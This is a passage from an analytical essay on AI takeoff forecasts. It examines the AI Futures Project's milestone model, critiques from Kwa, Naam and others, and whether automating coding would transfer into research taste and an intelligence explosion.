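| Superintelligence | Virtually all mental work, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional |

The model has three stages. Stage 1 ends with the automated coder. Stage 2 runs from there to the superhuman AI researcher, and its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste is at the start, and how quickly it improves. In stage 3, AI does all the research. Some simulations then reach superintelligence within months, while in others the explosion stalls until the company gets more chips.

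In the model, coding and taste both improve with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. If a company learns to train an equally good AI model with half the computing power, its effective compute has doubled. Better coding therefore improves taste only through the acceleration route, without direct transfer. Faster coding speeds up experiments, the experiments raise effective compute, and AI models trained with more effective compute have better taste.

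Still, the forecasters expect the two skills to improve together. They set up their simulations so that runs with fast progress in coding tend to have fast progress in taste. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, also guesses that research taste should be starting to improve significantly by the time agents make coding ten times faster. Expecting the skills to improve together would be reasonable if the same investments raised both, but it could be wrong if a company put most of its effort into coding.

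The first three milestones in the table concern AI research, and the other two concern everything else. The AI Futures Project estimates general ability from ability at AI research, and describes this part of its model as very rough.

### How the dates have moved

When the model came out in December 2025, its forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than in the calculations behind *AI 2027*. Part of the difference came from correcting a mistake in the old calculations, which implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find. Accounting for the limited supply of chips for experiments added about another year.

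The forecasts have since moved back towards the original story. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. If uplift is *u*<sub>0</sub> today and the part above 1 doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is:

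$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. The doublings get faster in the full model. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update quotes one version of Kokotajlo's forecast, with medians of October 2027 for the automated coder and November 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher.

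On November 10, Lifland and colleagues published much earlier dates. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup, which puts it five months ahead of the story. Even under Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

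When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data from one company, Anthropic.

Progress on other measures has been slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its numerical predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised in July to about 75%. AI may therefore be speeding up research ahead of schedule while the models are behind schedule, or the estimate of the speedup may be too high.

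### If only the coding gets faster

Suppose coding takes up a share *p* of the time on a research project, and AI makes it *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speedup of the whole project:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If coding is half the work and becomes 100 times faster, the project goes 1.98 times as fast. If coding is four fifths of the work, the project goes 4.8 times as fast. Speeding up coding further would barely help, because even if it took no time, the project would go only 2 or 5 times as fast, respectively. The remaining time would be what people need to choose the question, plan the experiments and interpret the results.

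Even these speedups assume there are enough chips. Suppose a team's engineers can code 15 experiments a month and its chips can run 20. If coding became instant, the team could run 20 experiments a month, a third more than before. Better coding agents couldn't raise that number further without more chips.

In practice the limit is softer, because researchers can run smaller experiments or prepare each one better. In the formula Tadepalli used to analyze Anthropic's speedup, progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 if the number of chips stays the same. A 4.8-fold increase in labour then makes progress 2.4 times as fast, and a 1.98-fold increase makes it about 1.5 times as fast.

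Automated coding could therefore be very valuable without causing an explosion. It would speed up research once, and further improvements in coding would add less and less. The AI Futures Project agrees, which is why it expects research taste to drive any explosion. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, adds that a company with a vast supply of AI labour could shift towards research that needs fewer chips. Chip supply would then limit research less, though nobody knows how much useful research of that kind there is.

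### What better taste is worth

Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it helps even when a company's chips are already busy. In the model, the best researcher at a company chooses experiments worth several times as much as the median researcher's. Lifland's median estimate of this ratio was 3.7 until August, when he raised it to 4.

Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human is twice as large, would then be nine above the median. If every three standard deviations multiply the value of an experiment by 3.7, the value at *z* standard deviations is:

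$$V(z) = 3.7^{\,z/3}$$

Nine standard deviations corresponds to 3.7³, or about 50, times the value of the median researcher's experiments. If the ratio were 4 instead of 3.7, it would be 64 times.

This extrapolation goes far beyond any evidence about people. If taste followed a normal distribution, only about one person in nine billion billion would be nine standard deviations above the median, so nobody has seen what such a person could do. The gains might also add up instead of multiplying. Three standard deviations would then add 2.7 to the value of an experiment, and nine would add 8.1, for a total of about 9 instead of 50. Both assumptions fit the two known points in the human range equally well.

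There may also be a limit to how much an AI can gain by choosing experiments better. If one in ten of a median researcher's experiments turns up something useful, choosing perfectly would produce ten times as many useful results. To reach a fiftyfold gain, each result would also have to be worth five times as much. That may be possible, since a new training method is worth far more than a slightly better setting for an old one. But the AI would have to come up with better experiments, not just choose the best from a list of ordinary ones.

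The model also needs an estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. The forecasters based theirs on how fast AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. This is an argument from correlation, because it assumes taste will improve as other skills do. Tests of taste support that assumption for choosing short experiments with a clear score, but much less for judging whole projects in advance.

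In a comment on the April forecasts for AI Futures Project readers, Lifland called this figure by far the most important one for how fast AI progresses after the automated coder. Kokotajlo had set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Changing only this figure to Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. In August, Lifland raised his value to 2.3 because of a forthcoming test of research taste.

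### When does research speed itself up?

An explosion requires AI to accelerate research and then keep accelerating it. Economists' models of research give a simple condition for this. Let *A* be the level of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort, and suppose that the proportional growth rate of *A* is:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here λ measures how much additional research effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

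While people do the research, *R* depends on how many researchers a company can hire. Once AI does it, better software also means more or better researchers, so *R* rises with *A*. If they rise in proportion, the growth rate becomes:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* raises its growth rate by 15%. If the two values are swapped, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%, so the software would still get better, but each doubling would take longer than the one before.

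The forecasters express the same condition as a ratio, *b*. It compares the time AI takes to double the speed of research with the time the previous doubling took:

$$b = 2^{\,\beta/\lambda - 1}$$

An intelligence explosion requires *b*, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, to be below 1. In the calculations behind *AI 2027*, it was about 0.7. If the first doubling of research speed took 12 months, the next two would take 8.4 and 5.9 months, and research would be 16 times as fast after about two and a half years. A similar test in the 2025 model assumes that only research taste improves. In Lifland's median case, *b* is 1.2, and the same 16-fold increase would take more than five years. But *b* is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

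On Lifland's December 2025 estimates, therefore, taste alone probably wouldn't cause an explosion, though the chance is far from negligible. Progress in the full model is faster than these figures suggest, because chips become more plentiful and coding keeps improving. But a company has to train a new AI model before it can use many of its software improvements. The AI Futures Project added this delay in August, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

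Nobody has measured λ or β in a company where AI does all the research. The available data come from a period when people did most of the research and companies hired more researchers every year. Those data may be a poor guide to a company with a million AI researchers and no more chips than before.

Cotra points out that if Anthropic's acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it compounds only if the feedback is strong enough, and one doubling of the pace isn't enough to tell. Because *b* compares the length of one doubling with that of the next, a single doubling is equally consistent with a *b* of 0.7 or 1.2.

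### A simpler model without separate taste

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing just one could move its date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, February 2026) reduces the model to eight parameters and doesn't separate research taste from engineering. Kwa regards the taste AI needs early on as continuous with the planning involved in coding, and he ignores superhuman taste.

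Let *f* be the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so a human workforce *L* can put *L*/(1 – *f*) into each remaining task. If *S* is the efficiency of the software and *C* is computing power, then:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{-\beta}$$

When AI does half the tasks, people have twice as much time for each remaining task, and when it does 99%, they have a hundred times as much. But labour has sharply diminishing returns in this model. Kwa's ranges imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same.

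The fraction *f* follows an S-shaped curve:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E/CS)^{v}}$$

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how quickly automation spreads after that. Under Kwa's assumptions, going from 50% to 73% of tasks requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The share of tasks automated approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. In most simulations, companies produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035 as they do now, partly because they keep adding chips. He built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He concludes more broadly that AI will transform research within about a decade if current trends continue, even if it never fully automates coding or develops superhuman research taste.

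The model produces this without an intelligence explosion. If α corresponds to λ, then β, which Kwa puts between 0.3 and 1, is larger than α in almost every simulation. Much of the progress that comes from feedback in the faster scenarios comes instead from growth in chips and staff.

Kwa's model places all research tasks on a single curve, so AI eventually learns to choose research questions in the same way as it learned to fix bugs. If AI never learned to choose questions, and that were 5% of the work, then *f*, the automated share, would stop at 95%, and people would never have more than 20 times as much time for each remaining task. The model therefore assumes that developers find some way to automate the tasks least like coding, but not that coding practice improves AI's research taste.

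### Where each step gets its skill

The experiments on transfer bear on some steps of the sequence much more than others:

| Step | Route it relies on | What the evidence on transfer predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Today's agents to automated coder | More practice at coding, with near transfer to messier software work | Large but uneven gains; agents do much worse when no program can score the work |
| Automated coder to superhuman AI researcher | Acceleration route, with the method route supplying taste | Little help from coding practice itself; good results from direct training where experiments give quick answers |
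| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | Acceleration route, with AI doing all the research | Almost nothing, since no study covers skill beyond the best humans |
| Superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI | Method route in each field, or a discovery that makes learning much faster | Progress at different speeds in different fields, depending on data and grading |

A company could get from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher by training research taste directly. It has records of thousands of its own experiments, and Pan and colleagues have shown that a model can learn from similar records to choose between two directions in a coding task. Faster coding would also produce more experiments to learn from. This could work well for decisions that a one-day experiment can settle, but it would be much slower for choosing between two research programmes.

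Taste also seems to need knowledge of a particular field, as it did for the psychologists in Schunn and Anderson's study. AI companies have more records of AI research than of any other field, so they are well placed to train taste in it. An AI that learned taste from those records might still choose poor experiments in biology.

The step from AI research to all other expert work is harder to justify. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls it the most important step in disagreements about superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually think outside factors, such as the need to collect data in other fields, will hold AI back. METR's report on Anthropic is about AI research, so it gives people who already expected AI to stall before becoming generally superhuman no reason to change their minds.

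The forecasters' best answer is that slow learning is itself a research problem. Today's models need huge amounts of practice and don't keep learning from experience as people do. Kokotajlo takes both limitations seriously, but expects breakthroughs of this kind to start soon after AI has dramatically accelerated research. A medical student becomes a competent doctor after seeing perhaps a few thousand patients, so it is possible to learn from far less practice than current models get. If AI researchers found a method that efficient, developers would no longer need huge collections of graded cases for every field.

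The model defines top-expert-dominating AI as AI that can automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. Such an AI could start without knowing tax law, as long as it could learn it within those months. This is transfer in Bransford and Schwartz's sense, in which earlier learning makes later learning faster.

That argument is strong for work where most of the necessary knowledge is already written down, such as much of tax law. It is weaker where the knowledge doesn't exist yet, because even the most efficient learner can't find out from a patient's records what an untested drug would do over five years. But human experts don't know this either, so an AI could match them without it. The harder case is knowledge that experts have but never write down, such as how an experienced manager can tell that a team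 is about to fall apart.

### What survives without direct transfer

The sequence in *AI 2027* could still happen even if practice at coding improved only coding, because companies could train research taste separately and then use AI researchers to extend the training to other fields. It would probably take longer, since each of those steps would need its own data.

Kwa's path would also remain possible, with the same proviso. So would a narrower explosion, in which AI becomes superhuman at AI research but remains mediocre at law and management for years. Models would learn more and more efficiently from the data they had, while companies were still looking for a way to grade legal strategies. The early stages might look identical to those of a general explosion, because scores on coding and AI research benchmarks would rise just as fast.

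A scenario in which only coding is automated also remains plausible, but it isn't an intelligence explosion. Research becomes a few times faster and is then limited by how quickly people decide what to do next.

Only the popular version of the scenario depends on direct transfer. In that version, an AI with a superhuman coding score must already be, or be about to become, a superhuman scientist and doctor. The experiments give almost no support for this claim, and the AI Futures Model doesn't use it.

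### Is an automated coder as close as it looks?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement. His strongest evidence so far, from November, concerns the very start of the sequence. He compared the time horizons in *AI 2027* with his estimates of AI's time horizons on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's was about 16 minutes, which implies roughly 30 hours in *AI 2027*.

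Naam also found that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's time horizon on real work grew much more slowly than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the automated coder is much further away than the benchmarks suggest, and the scenario's later milestones are delayed too. Naam is in effect arguing that skill at tidy tasks carries over poorly to untidy ones, which fits the evidence on transfer.

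AI may progress rapidly on tidy tasks while remaining weak at messy ones. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. Even among those, he expected AI to succeed 90% of the time only on tasks that take people hours or days. An AI like that could rewrite a company's training code to run faster and still fail at a vague request from a colleague.

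AI has also been useful despite its short horizon on real work. Engineers can divide a project into pieces that agents can handle, then check each piece. This may be how AI could double the pace at Anthropic, if METR is right, while still failing at many longer tasks. But an automated coder would have to work without engineers to divide up the project and check the results.

A reader raised the same problem in a comment on the AI Futures Project's August update. The reader argued that no matter how much AI speeds up a programmer, it produces nothing without one, so a company needs evidence that AI can work alone. A reply defended the extrapolation on the grounds that AI is gradually taking over the work and will eventually be able to do all of it. That may be true, but a smooth trend in speed could hide a few tasks that only people can do, such as working out what a vague request means. A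 company would notice those tasks only when it tried to do without its engineers.

### Is the singularity already here?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks we are in the early stages of the singularity, which he defines as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. One of his examples is an AI system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the kinds of problem on which quantum computers can have a large advantage. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems.

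This is the proponents' most concrete argument, because it is about research that AI has already done. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits Clark's definition too, since computers confirmed it before mathematicians could fully explain it.

But Clark's singularity is easier to reach than an intelligence explosion. It requires AI to produce results faster than people can understand them, and AI could do that in mathematics alone without getting better at research. AI can also test a mathematical idea with almost no time or computing power, whereas a new way to train a language model might need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works. AI could therefore produce a great many new theorems without speeding up the development of its successors.
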